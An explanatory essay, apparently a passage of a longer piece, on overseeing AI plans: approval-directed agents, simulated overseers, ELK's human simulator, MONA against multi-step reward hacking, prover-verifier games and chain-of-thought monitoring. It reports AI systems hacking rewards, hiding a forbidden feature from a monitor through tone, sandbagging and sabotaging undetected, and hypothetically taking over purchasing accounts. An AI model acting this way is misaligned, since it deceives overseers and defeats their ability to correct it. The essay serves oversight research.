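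More capable models may not be better at describing themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models' descriptions of how they behave across situations did not improve with capability. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves mixed.

Karvonen and colleagues found that, after training, small outside models predicted the target's behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had no special training on the target. The hospital might therefore be able to predict its AI's behaviour by training a small model on records of it. But the outside models were about the same size as the target, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can learn to predict a much stronger one.

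### Short questions and long plans

None of these experiments tests whether anyone can predict a long plan that an AI agent will carry out. The observers predict a yes or no, a category or a short answer. Even in Karvonen and colleagues' study, only about 9% of the conversations used to find behaviours involved AI agents, and each prediction was about a single behaviour.

One of those cases shows how much narrower this task is than reviewing a plan. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of a channel named "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting. The predictor only had to decide whether changing that default would change the call, not predict which tools Gemma would use next or what it would do with the results.

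Small errors can add up quickly over a long plan. If the pharmacist predicts each step with 90% accuracy, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of getting all of a 20-step plan right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because she might know the AI's general approach and get almost every step right, or misjudge its first decision and get the rest wrong. She also doesn't need to foresee every step to notice a dangerous one, but the experiments with short questions don't show how often she would notice it.

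There is even less evidence about people than about models. Hong and Roth's students predicted GPT-4, a model from 2023, and most were not experts on AI explanations. The AlphaZero study tested four very good chess players, but they were predicting chess moves. An experienced pharmacist who works with the same AI every day might predict it much better than the students did, or she might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

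The experiments measure whether an observer can predict a model's output, but the pharmacist would also need to predict what happens when someone acts on that output. She would also need to know whether she can trust the explanations of a model that is trying to hide its reasoning. The models in the main tests of explanations had no clear reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues say it is still unknown whether explanations that are accurate in these tests would stay accurate if a model did.

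## Can a simulated overseer stand in for a real one?

In every test so far, people or weaker models predict an AI, but an AI can also predict its human overseer. An AI that handles 900 orders a night isn't much use if it has to wait for the head pharmacist's opinion on each one, but it might be able to predict what she would say. A *simulated overseer* is a predictive model of what the human overseer would expect, say or approve, which the AI consults instead of asking the overseer. It could be used to approve the AI's actions, identify which parts of a plan would surprise the overseer, or check an argument one step at a time.

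### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent* takes the action it expects its overseer would rate most highly if she considered it at length. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to serve its goal best. An approval-directed chess program, for example, looks for the move its overseer would think best rather than the move that is actually best.

An approval-directed agent therefore does only what looks good to both itself and its overseer. If the pharmacist would never rate the reordering scheme highly, however long she studied it, the AI won't adopt it. But if the AI can predict what she would conclude after a month's study, it doesn't have to wait a month, and it might adopt good schemes that the real pharmacist has no time to understand.

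Christiano expects this design's failures to be mild. If the pharmacist rates plans carelessly, the AI will behave carelessly too, and she will probably notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from her.

She also has to choose her ratings sensibly. Christiano imagines an AI deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The AI believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If she always gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, the expected ratings are

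crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and the AI drives across. Suppose she instead gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating rises to 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, and the AI takes the detour.

A reader pointed out a worse problem. If the AI describes every possible action to a simulated overseer and picks the one she rates highest, it may find a description that brainwashes her into approving. Christiano replied that the overseer should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, though he accepted that a long enough search would still find actions she misjudges. He also wanted the AI's internal steps to be governed by her approval, so that it searches only in ways she would endorse, which presumably excludes searching for sentences that hypnotise her.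 But she could misjudge the internal steps too, so this may just move the errors from her ratings of actions to her ratings of those steps.

### The pseudo-genie

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about predicted approval in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. The entry describes a "genie", an AI that carries out limited orders from people and can check with them before and during the work. Christiano asked what would happen if prediction replaced most of the checking. Whenever the genie would consult a person, his *pseudo-genie* does so only with some small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the reply and acts as if it had received it.

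He wanted this because the work for people could grow exponentially. To answer one of the genie's questions, a person may need advice from other AIs, which have questions of their own.

Christiano made two claims:

1. The pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.
2. If the person behaves sensibly, the only inaccurate predictions that matter are those that seem obviously and badly wrong.

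The first claim is almost true by definition, because a pseudo-genie that predicts every reply correctly does what the genie would have done. Yudkowsky accepted it with some provisos, including that people might behave differently once the AI stops asking them most of its questions. Suppose the AI simulates the pharmacist's answers to 99 questions and asks her the hundredth. If she had answered them all herself, she might have noticed a pattern. Because she sees only the last question, she may give a worse answer to it, even though the AI predicted the other 99 answers correctly.

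His larger worry was that the AIs we would want to build could not reliably predict people when it matters most. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. The person finds this absurd, but it was a reasonable guess from what the AI had seen. The first account takeover could be like the tenth barrel, because the pharmacist's approval of hundreds of supplier switches is weak evidence of how she would react to a takeover.

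Small errors can also add up. Suppose the pharmacist asks who controls the purchasing accounts about once in every 100 orders. For any single order, the AI's best guess is that she won't ask, and this is right 99% of the time. But an AI that always acts on its best guess will never face the question. It could avoid this by drawing her replies at random, in proportion to how likely each one is. The chance that the question comes up within 100 orders would then be

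1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and within 500 orders it would be over 99%. This works only if the AI has learned that she sometimes asks.

Christiano expected some of the AI's predictions to be wrong, but he thought the resulting failures would not look malignant. The AI might misjudge a pharmacist and buy the wrong brand of saline, but it doesn't need a subtle model of her to predict that she won't give an order that would kill her. He also thought an AI could learn to recognise most instructions that a person would strongly object to.

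Yudkowsky replied that the disaster need not involve a prediction error. A powerful search for plans that she would approve may find an extreme plan that she would mistakenly approve. The AI correctly predicts her approval, and the plan kills her. Christiano's first claim is only that a good simulation is about as safe as the person it simulates. The example is consistent with that claim, because a genie that actually asked her would also have failed. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past a model of her objections, and said this should never happen.

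The predictor could also misjudge what people approve of. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reported Yudkowsky's objection that it might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and then kill its users because the maximum requires it. Christiano himself raised a stranger possibility, that the AI might suspect it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person, and start predicting the superintelligence's replies. He set this possibility aside for the sake of the argument.

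It is unclear how well current models would simulate a real overseer. The model judges in Hong and Roth's experiment often disagreed with the students, but they were trying to predict GPT-4, not the students.

Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to build a genie that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large effects it expects, so that people can check them. Such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about how AI burrito-making affects society in the long term. Christiano doubted that anyone could tell an AI to avoid harm without having it predict what its user would consider harmful.

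### Reporting what would surprise the overseer

An AI can help people check its plans by telling them what they have probably missed. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* includes this among six levels of AI, ranked by how much they use a model of what their users want or believe:

| Level | What the AI does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Leaves the user to veto side effects | Proposes to end shortages by turning patients away |
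| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Avoids effects that people generally care about | Rules out plans that endanger patients |
| Do What You Know I Understood | Reports where it expects something the user doesn't | Warns the pharmacist that the takeover will lock her out of the accounts |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Uses a psychological model to predict what the user wants | Guesses that she wants fewer shortages for the patients' sake |
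| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Notices when more knowledge might change the user's mind | Warns her about a side effect of a drug she is about to stockpile |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what the user would want if she were as smart as the AI | Runs purchasing as a much wiser pharmacist would |

*Do What You Know I Understood* relies mainly on a model of the pharmacist's beliefs. When she looks at the account takeover, she may think only about drug stocks. The AI predicts that she expects to keep her access to the accounts. It expects her to lose that access, so it tells her, and she can then reject the plan using her own judgement. If the AI told her about every such difference between her expectations and its own, she would have much of what informed oversight requires.

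It can't usefully report every difference to her, though, because its predictions probably differ from hers on the exact hour of every delivery and the number of boxes on every pallet. It therefore also has to estimate which differences she would care about.

Arbital suggests that a model of the user may be less risky if the AI uses it only to flag problems in plans that come from elsewhere. But an accurate model of the pharmacist's mind would make it easier for the AI to deceive her if something else went wrong. A sufficiently detailed simulation might even have experiences, and running it could then harm the simulated person.

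The user may also be tempted to skip the checks if the AI nearly always guesses her wishes correctly. Arbital warns against skipping them when the guesses are right 99% of the time instead of 99.999999%. With 900 orders a night, 99% accuracy means nine mistakes a night, while 99.999999% means about one mistake in 300 years.

### Plans close to what the overseer expects

The AI could change its plan to avoid a surprise instead of reporting it. Kambhampati, Chakraborti and colleagues have worked on this approach, called *explicable planning*, for robots. The robot has one model of the task, including the available actions and their costs, and another of how the human sees the task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) assumes that the human expects one of the plans that would be lowest-cost if her view of the task were right. The robot measures how far each of its plans is from the nearest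 expected one.

*Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) looks for a plan that reaches the goal while keeping down both its cost and its distance from what the human expects. A simple way to combine the two is to minimise

cost + *w* × distance,

where *w* is the extra cost worth paying to bring the plan one unit closer to what she expects. Suppose the reordering scheme costs 10 and has a distance of 5, while the supplier switch costs 12 and has a distance of 1. They score 10 + 5*w* and 12 + *w*, which are equal when *w* is 0.5. Below that weight the AI chooses the scheme, and above it the AI chooses the supplier switch. At a weight of 1, for example, the scores are 15 and 13.

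This is more flexible than requiring the pharmacist to predict the plan, which would exclude the scheme however much it saved. But the result depends heavily on how the hospital measures distance. A planner might compare the actions in two plans, or the states they pass through. Suppose the account takeover costs 9 and consists of ordinary orders plus one change of credentials. If each unexpected action counts as 1, the takeover has a distance of 1 and beats both other plans at every weight. If the hospital counts a change of credentials as 20, the takeover scores 19 at a weight of 0.5 and loses to the other plans, which score 12.5.

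*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) measures closeness by cost, so a plan is close if the human would think its cost is almost as low as the best plan's. It also mentions planners that learn the measure from interacting with people.

Finding an explicable plan is harder than scoring one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that a planner building plans step by step can't safely discard those that begin to look strange, because each new action can make a plan look either more or less strange. An order for another fridge might puzzle the pharmacist until she sees the order for the vaccines that will go in it.

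### Changing the expectation instead

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) takes the opposite approach. The robot keeps the plan it rates best and corrects the human's understanding of the task until she rates that plan best too. In the earlier grid example, the robot would tell the observer that its arm would hit the wall on the direct route, and the observer would then expect the detour.

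Suppose the pharmacist thinks the reordering scheme would cost 14, because porters would have to count every ward's stock by hand, so she prefers the supplier switch at 12. The AI tells her that scanners now do the counting. Her estimate falls to 10, and she now expects the scheme. The AI didn't have to explain how it forecasts each ward's use.

An explanation that corrects a supervisor's beliefs has to show that the plan is better than the alternatives, not only that it would work. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) studied such explanations in a mock set-up where a robot may need to explain its plans to a supervisor with a limited view of a changing environment. One kind of explanation corrects only the supervisor's beliefs about actions in the plan. It shows that the robot can carry out the plan, but not that the plan is the best one, and it may include irrelevant facts.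 Another kind makes the fewest corrections needed for the plan to look best to the supervisor.

The method assumes that the robot is right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) says that a robot that knew its model was wrong should already have changed it, so an explanation amounts to asking the human to change her model. The formal set-up also gives the human and the robot the same goal, so it cannot represent a misaligned plan.

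If the AI might be misaligned, the pharmacist shouldn't settle for the smallest set of corrections. Suppose she rejects the account takeover only because she thinks it is expensive. One true fact about its cost could make it seem like the best plan to her, and the AI could stop there without mentioning the credentials. She would be safer demanding an explanation that no further true fact could overturn, but for that she needs an AI that looks for facts against its own plan.

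### Simulated review, one step at a time

Barstad, a writer on AI alignment, proposes using simulated people to check arguments instead of whole plans. Suppose the AI has to argue that, under a plan, only the pharmacist can change the account credentials. It breaks the argument into small pieces, each containing an assumption or a step of reasoning, and links them in an *argument network*. Another system predicts how human reviewers would respond to each piece, including whether they would agree with it and find the wording clear. A scoring rule then turns these predictions into a score for the whole network.

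The simulated reviewers judge each piece on its own, preferably without knowing what the argument is about. One reviewer might see only two lines of code and decide whether the second follows from the first. In *debate*, a better-known proposal, two AIs argue before a human judge, who may hear only part of the argument.

An AI trained to get a high score has an incentive to fool the reviewers. Barstad would test whether it can by asking it for two networks, one for a claim and one against it. If both score highly, nobody should trust the scoring rule. He calls this room to support both sides *wiggle room* and would have other AIs search for scoring rules that minimize it. For example, a rule could give special weight to reviewers who are unusually hard to fool. If most pieces are each rejected by fewer than 0.1% of these reviewers, but one is rejected by 1%, that piece deserves suspicion.

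Restricting the form of the arguments may also help, because it leaves AIs fewer ways to mislead. Even a perfect chess player will lose to a mediocre one after giving up enough pieces. Barstad suggests making every part of an argument follow one of a short list of templates. The AIs that design scoring rules might also cheat by writing a rule that favours one conclusion, so he would limit the rules they can propose and give each part of a rule access to only as much of the argument as it needs.

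Barstad accepts that a rule with little wiggle room can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the reviewers share a blind spot about one way to change the credentials, so they accept the false argument that only the pharmacist can change them and reject the true argument that the AI can too. Only one network scores highly, so the test doesn't detect the error.

The AI also has to try equally hard on both sides, and Barstad leaves open how to make sure it does. An AI that wants control of the accounts could deliberately argue badly against its own plan. Barstad is cautiously optimistic about the method, but he suspects it might suit mathematics and computer science better than fields with vaguer terms. The method also needs accurate predictions of the reviewers' answers. To test those predictions, someone has to show the arguments to real people, and it may be unwise to let a superintelligent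 AI write whatever it likes for them to read.

### The human simulator

A faithful simulation of a person will be fooled by whatever would fool that person. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show how an AI could end up using such a simulation even if its developers only wanted it to tell the truth.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some series are far too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show.

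The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

But the reporter could learn to predict what a person would conclude instead. Suppose the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the AI's coordinates and gives the matching description. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, without using the coordinates.

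| Is the diamond still there? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case: nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy case: a robber visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| Hard case: a robber takes it, but the AI has tampered with the camera | No | No | Yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, and so score equally, unless the people who supply the answers make a mistake. The human simulator then scores higher because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two training would produce. They think adding cameras is sensible but might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan.

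An AI uses a human simulator on purpose when it acts on the pharmacist's predicted approval or predicts what reviewers will think of an argument. Do What You Know I Understood needs a human simulator to work out what the pharmacist expects and a direct translator to put what the AI expects into terms she understands. If training produces a human simulator for both jobs, the two sets of expectations will always match, so the AI will never report a surprise.

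### Learning from an overseer who is sometimes fooled

A model of the overseer's mistakes can be useful if it helps interpret her ratings instead of replacing them. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had succeeded and rated it highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the rating to what the person believed had happened. If she gave a high rating because she thought the hand was holding the ball, the AI should learn that she wants the hand to grasp the ball.

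They describe each outcome by its features, and assume that a person's values add up across them. For an outcome with several features,

true value = sum of (real strength of feature × value of feature)

rating = sum of (strength she believes the feature has × value of feature)

The AI doesn't know the values, but it can often work them out from the rater's ratings if it knows both the real features and the ones she believes are there.

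One of their examples involves an evaluator who overlooks a security hole in a program. Here is a simplified version, in which she values working code at +2 and a security hole at −10:

| Program | Real features | Features she notices | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, security hole | Works | +2 |
| B | Works, security hole | Works, security hole | −8 |

If the AI sees only her rating of program A, it learns that working code is worth +2 but not whether she hates or loves security holes. Her rating of −8 for program B shows that a hole must be worth −8 − 2 = −10. The AI can then calculate that program A is really worth 2 − 10 = −8, although she rated it +2.

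Lang and Forré prove a general result about when this works. They define the *ambiguity* as everything that could still be wrong about the inferred true values after the AI has seen all the ratings. In symbols, it is

Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱).

Here ker(ℰ) contains every change to the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same. The set 𝒱 contains the feature values that are possible given what the AI already knows about the person, and Λ turns feature values into the true values of outcomes. With program A alone, changing the value of a security hole affects the program's true value but none of the ratings, so there is some ambiguity.

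The ambiguity is zero if the AI can build the real features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the person thought she saw. In the example, program A's real features are exactly what she saw in program B. Knowledge about her values can also remove ambiguity. If the AI knows that she considers a security hole exactly as bad as a crash, and she has rated a program she saw crash, it doesn't need program B.

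So the pharmacist needs to catch only some of the plans that change the credentials, but the AI has to know which ones she caught.

Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it has no ambiguity and can represent every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows. They suggest building one from two versions of a very capable AI. The first version's internal activity would represent an outcome's real features, and the second's would represent what a person believes about the outcome, perhaps because its prompt tells it to think like a typical human evaluator. The second could also be an earlier version from the same training run, which would be less capable and might share the person's blind spots. Researchers would train a simple linear function to predict the person's ratings from the second version's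 activity, then apply the same function to the first version's activity to estimate the true values.

Lang and Forré have not tested whether a model can simulate an evaluator's beliefs, and they call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model that imitates a person may change only what it writes, not its internal activity. They cite evidence that a model's internal activity sometimes shows whether a statement is true even when the model gives a false answer. But they also cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose internal activity could predict the brain activity of people doing the same task.

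They leave the case of a slightly inaccurate belief model to later work, but a single mistake in the model could matter a great deal. Suppose the evaluator gives +2 both to a working program with no security hole and to program A, which has a hole she didn't notice. If the AI wrongly believes she noticed it, it will conclude that she doesn't mind security holes.

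## Can training keep an AI to plans its overseer can foresee?

An overseer who can only reject plans can't change what the AI learned in training. If training rewarded plans that the head pharmacist can't follow, the AI will keep proposing them and she will have to keep rejecting them. Developers could instead try to train an AI that never learns to propose such plans, or one that writes out its work so that a weaker reader can check it.

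### Credit for a move nobody understands

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it, so an AI can learn a plan whose purpose no person has noticed. Suppose the ordering AI trains in a simulated hospital where each run has two steps. In the first step, it either forecasts what the wards will need or gives itself permission to edit the log where nurses record shortages. Neither action earns points by itself. In the second step, it earns up to 10 points, with more points for fewer shortages in the log. After a forecast, it can order sensibly and score 7. With permission to edit the log, it can delete every entry and score 10, so training reinforces giving itself that permission.

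This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would object to if they understood it. It is a *multi-step* hack because the AI needs both steps to get the 10 points.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that stops reinforcing set-up moves of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action gets credit for its immediate reward, plus the overseer's estimate of how much it will help later on. It gets nothing for the rewards that actually come later. In situation *s*ᵢ, the two methods reinforce the action *a* with the highest value of

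ordinary training: *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + expected sum of γ^(*j*−*i*) × *r*(*s*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ) over all later steps *j*

MONA: *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*)

Here *r* and *r*ᴵ are the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The number γ is between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the first step in the example works out like this:

| First step | Reward now | Reward in step two | Approval | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
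|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the wards' needs | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Get permission to edit the log | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The pharmacist gives the second move no approval because she can't see how it would help end the shortages, and she doesn't have to suspect the AI of anything. MONA would still reward deleting entries in the second step, but an AI that has learned to forecast never gets permission to delete them.

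MONA is meant to keep an AI to strategies that people can already judge, whereas much oversight research aims to widen that range. In a post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the method produces agents whose long-term plans "follow strategies that humans can predict". MONA is similar to Christiano's approval-directed agents, but it uses the overseer's approval to train the AI, and nobody has to consult the overseer about each action afterwards.

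Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, for example by making a move look more promising than it is.

### Easy tests, gloomy summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per run.

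In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward, but its code did better on the separate tests.

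In another experiment, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on that version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to use the tone to decide. When trained with MONA instead, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

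The last environment is a small grid in which a program is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but a program that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures for a neural network from the original team's published data. After ordinary training, the network hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, those figures were 0% and 99.9%.

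Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to produce reward hacking. In the programming environment, they had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn. The results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it targets, but we can't tell from two-step tasks and a toy grid how well it would work for an AI that runs a hospital's purchasing for months.

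### Approval has to come before the results

MONA stops working if the overseer bases her approval of a step on its outcome. Suppose the pharmacist rates the first step only after the log comes back empty. She will probably rate it highly, which again gives that step credit for the 10 points.

Farquhar and colleagues found that simulated results can cause the same problem. In the loan environment, they had a fixed model make the decision from each summary, and used its score as the approval for that summary. The model in training learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the fixed model detected it.

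Expert forecasts can fail in this way too. If the pharmacist asked a prediction market how well each move would turn out, traders might realise that an AI with access to the log will score highly. The market price would then favour approving the move without revealing the reason. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the team, therefore restricts feedback about the future to paths that a trusted human can imagine and approve.

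The overseer can still choose how strict to be. At the strictest, she approves a move only if it would help her finish the job herself, which means she needs a complete plan of her own. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge, without seeing what the AI does next, how useful the move would be if the AI carried on from there. Such a judgment is closer to predicting consequences than to predicting the plan, and it allows some plans she would not have come up with.

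Since nobody can rate millions of moves by hand, a developer would probably train a model to give approval on the overseer's behalf. Heath tried this in the camera grid. His best version never hacked the reward, but did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes this to too little training. His runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. A program that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to learn to block the camera first, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

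### What MONA gives up and what it lets through

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move with MONA, because people didn't foresee its value. Similarly, the ordering AI might never learn the reordering scheme's tactic of letting cheap drugs run low if the pharmacist sees no point in it. The AI could explain the tactic before she rates it, but training would then also reward explanations that are merely persuasive.

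A developer can recover some of this lost ability by using real rewards for the next few steps and approval for everything after that. In the camera grid, a longer horizon partly made up for poor approval but also made reward hacking more likely.

The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and patch those systems' hacks. It may be hard to tell when that changes. As long as people can see the hacks, patching them is less of a burden than using MONA. Once people can't see them, the AI will appear to be doing well, and a developer will have little reason to accept the worse measured performance that comes with MONA.

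The method also doesn't prevent a bad plan that the overseer approves. Putting the purchasing accounts under the AI's credentials is the first step of the account takeover, but if the pharmacist thinks it is a sensible way to speed up ordering, she will rate it highly, and MONA will train the AI to do it.

MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that lists the answers the tests expect. The overseer therefore has to judge each step accurately. If "manage purchasing for a year" counted as one step, the AI could do almost anything within it, and MONA would make no difference.

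MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. An AI might also have picked up an unintended goal that happened to fit its training, and *MONA three month later* says the method does not address that directly. (MONA can remove some bad habits that are already there. In the camera grid, it trained the hack out of a program that started with it.)

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

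MONA relies on the overseer understanding the purpose of a move, and an AI that presents its work clearly would make that easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train for this clarity using school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy but made its solutions longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

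The researchers then had a strong model, the *prover*, play a game against a *verifier* that had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

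The prover's new solutions then go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks from earlier rounds stop working. Ideally, the verifier eventually accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (*completeness*) and rejects every incorrect solution, however well a prover disguises it (*soundness*).

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution used the false equation 9 × 5 = 36 and gave his age as 36. A later one contained an error that a hurried reader could easily miss. It multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did all the arithmetic correctly, and arrived at 75.

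Over the rounds, people got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used only a small model's judgements. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as before training, but the prover had gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although that result is from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

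The results depended on how much weaker the verifier was than the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. When the two models were the same size, the verifier did not get harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could anticipate its mistakes. Poor training settings might explain both failures. If they don't, a hospital training its AI against a weaker model would have to choose one that was weaker by the right amount.

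### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the legibility tax was larger than it had to be because a single model was both solving the problem and writing up the solution for the verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates these tasks. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer, and a *translator* learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

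| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both jobs | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The model that did both jobs also had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score.

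A translator has to keep the solver's answer, but it can support that answer with an argument the solver never used. This is fine in maths, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. But the pharmacist could read a sound argument that the account takeover will end the shortages and learn nothing about why the AI chose the takeover. Training a prover or a translator also requires problems with known answers, which hospitals don't have for their purchasing plans.

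### Reading the reasoning itself

The pharmacist might learn more from what the AI writes while it is still deciding. Language models often work through a hard problem in ordinary language before they answer or act. A person or a weaker model can read this *chain of thought* as a draft of the plan, and stop the AI if the draft describes something bad. The simulation experiments also showed that this reasoning can be more useful for predicting a model's answers than a justification written afterwards.

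*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that a model can't complete a hard enough task without writing down its reasoning, where a monitor can see it. But a change in what training rewards, or a design in which the model reasons with internal numbers instead of words, could make the text unreadable. The second paper proposes that developers track *legibility* (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any generally capable language model can grade both.

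Readable text can still leave out what matters, as the loan summaries did. The monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality does not seem to explain the omission. The MONA team discovered that in one experiment they had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. *MONA three month later* suggests that ordinary safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision, so hinting was easier to learn. In the same way, a developer might train a model not to reason openly about deception, later reward it for results that require deception, and end up with a model that deceives people without ever writing about it.

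Training the chain of thought to be more readable might not help. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any such pressure could make a model more likely to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a separate model to translate it.

### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines monitorability, in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, as how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves.

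Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

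OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. But monitorability also declined in its standard evaluations. In its technical report on Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company calls the decrease "substantial" and says it appears at most output lengths.

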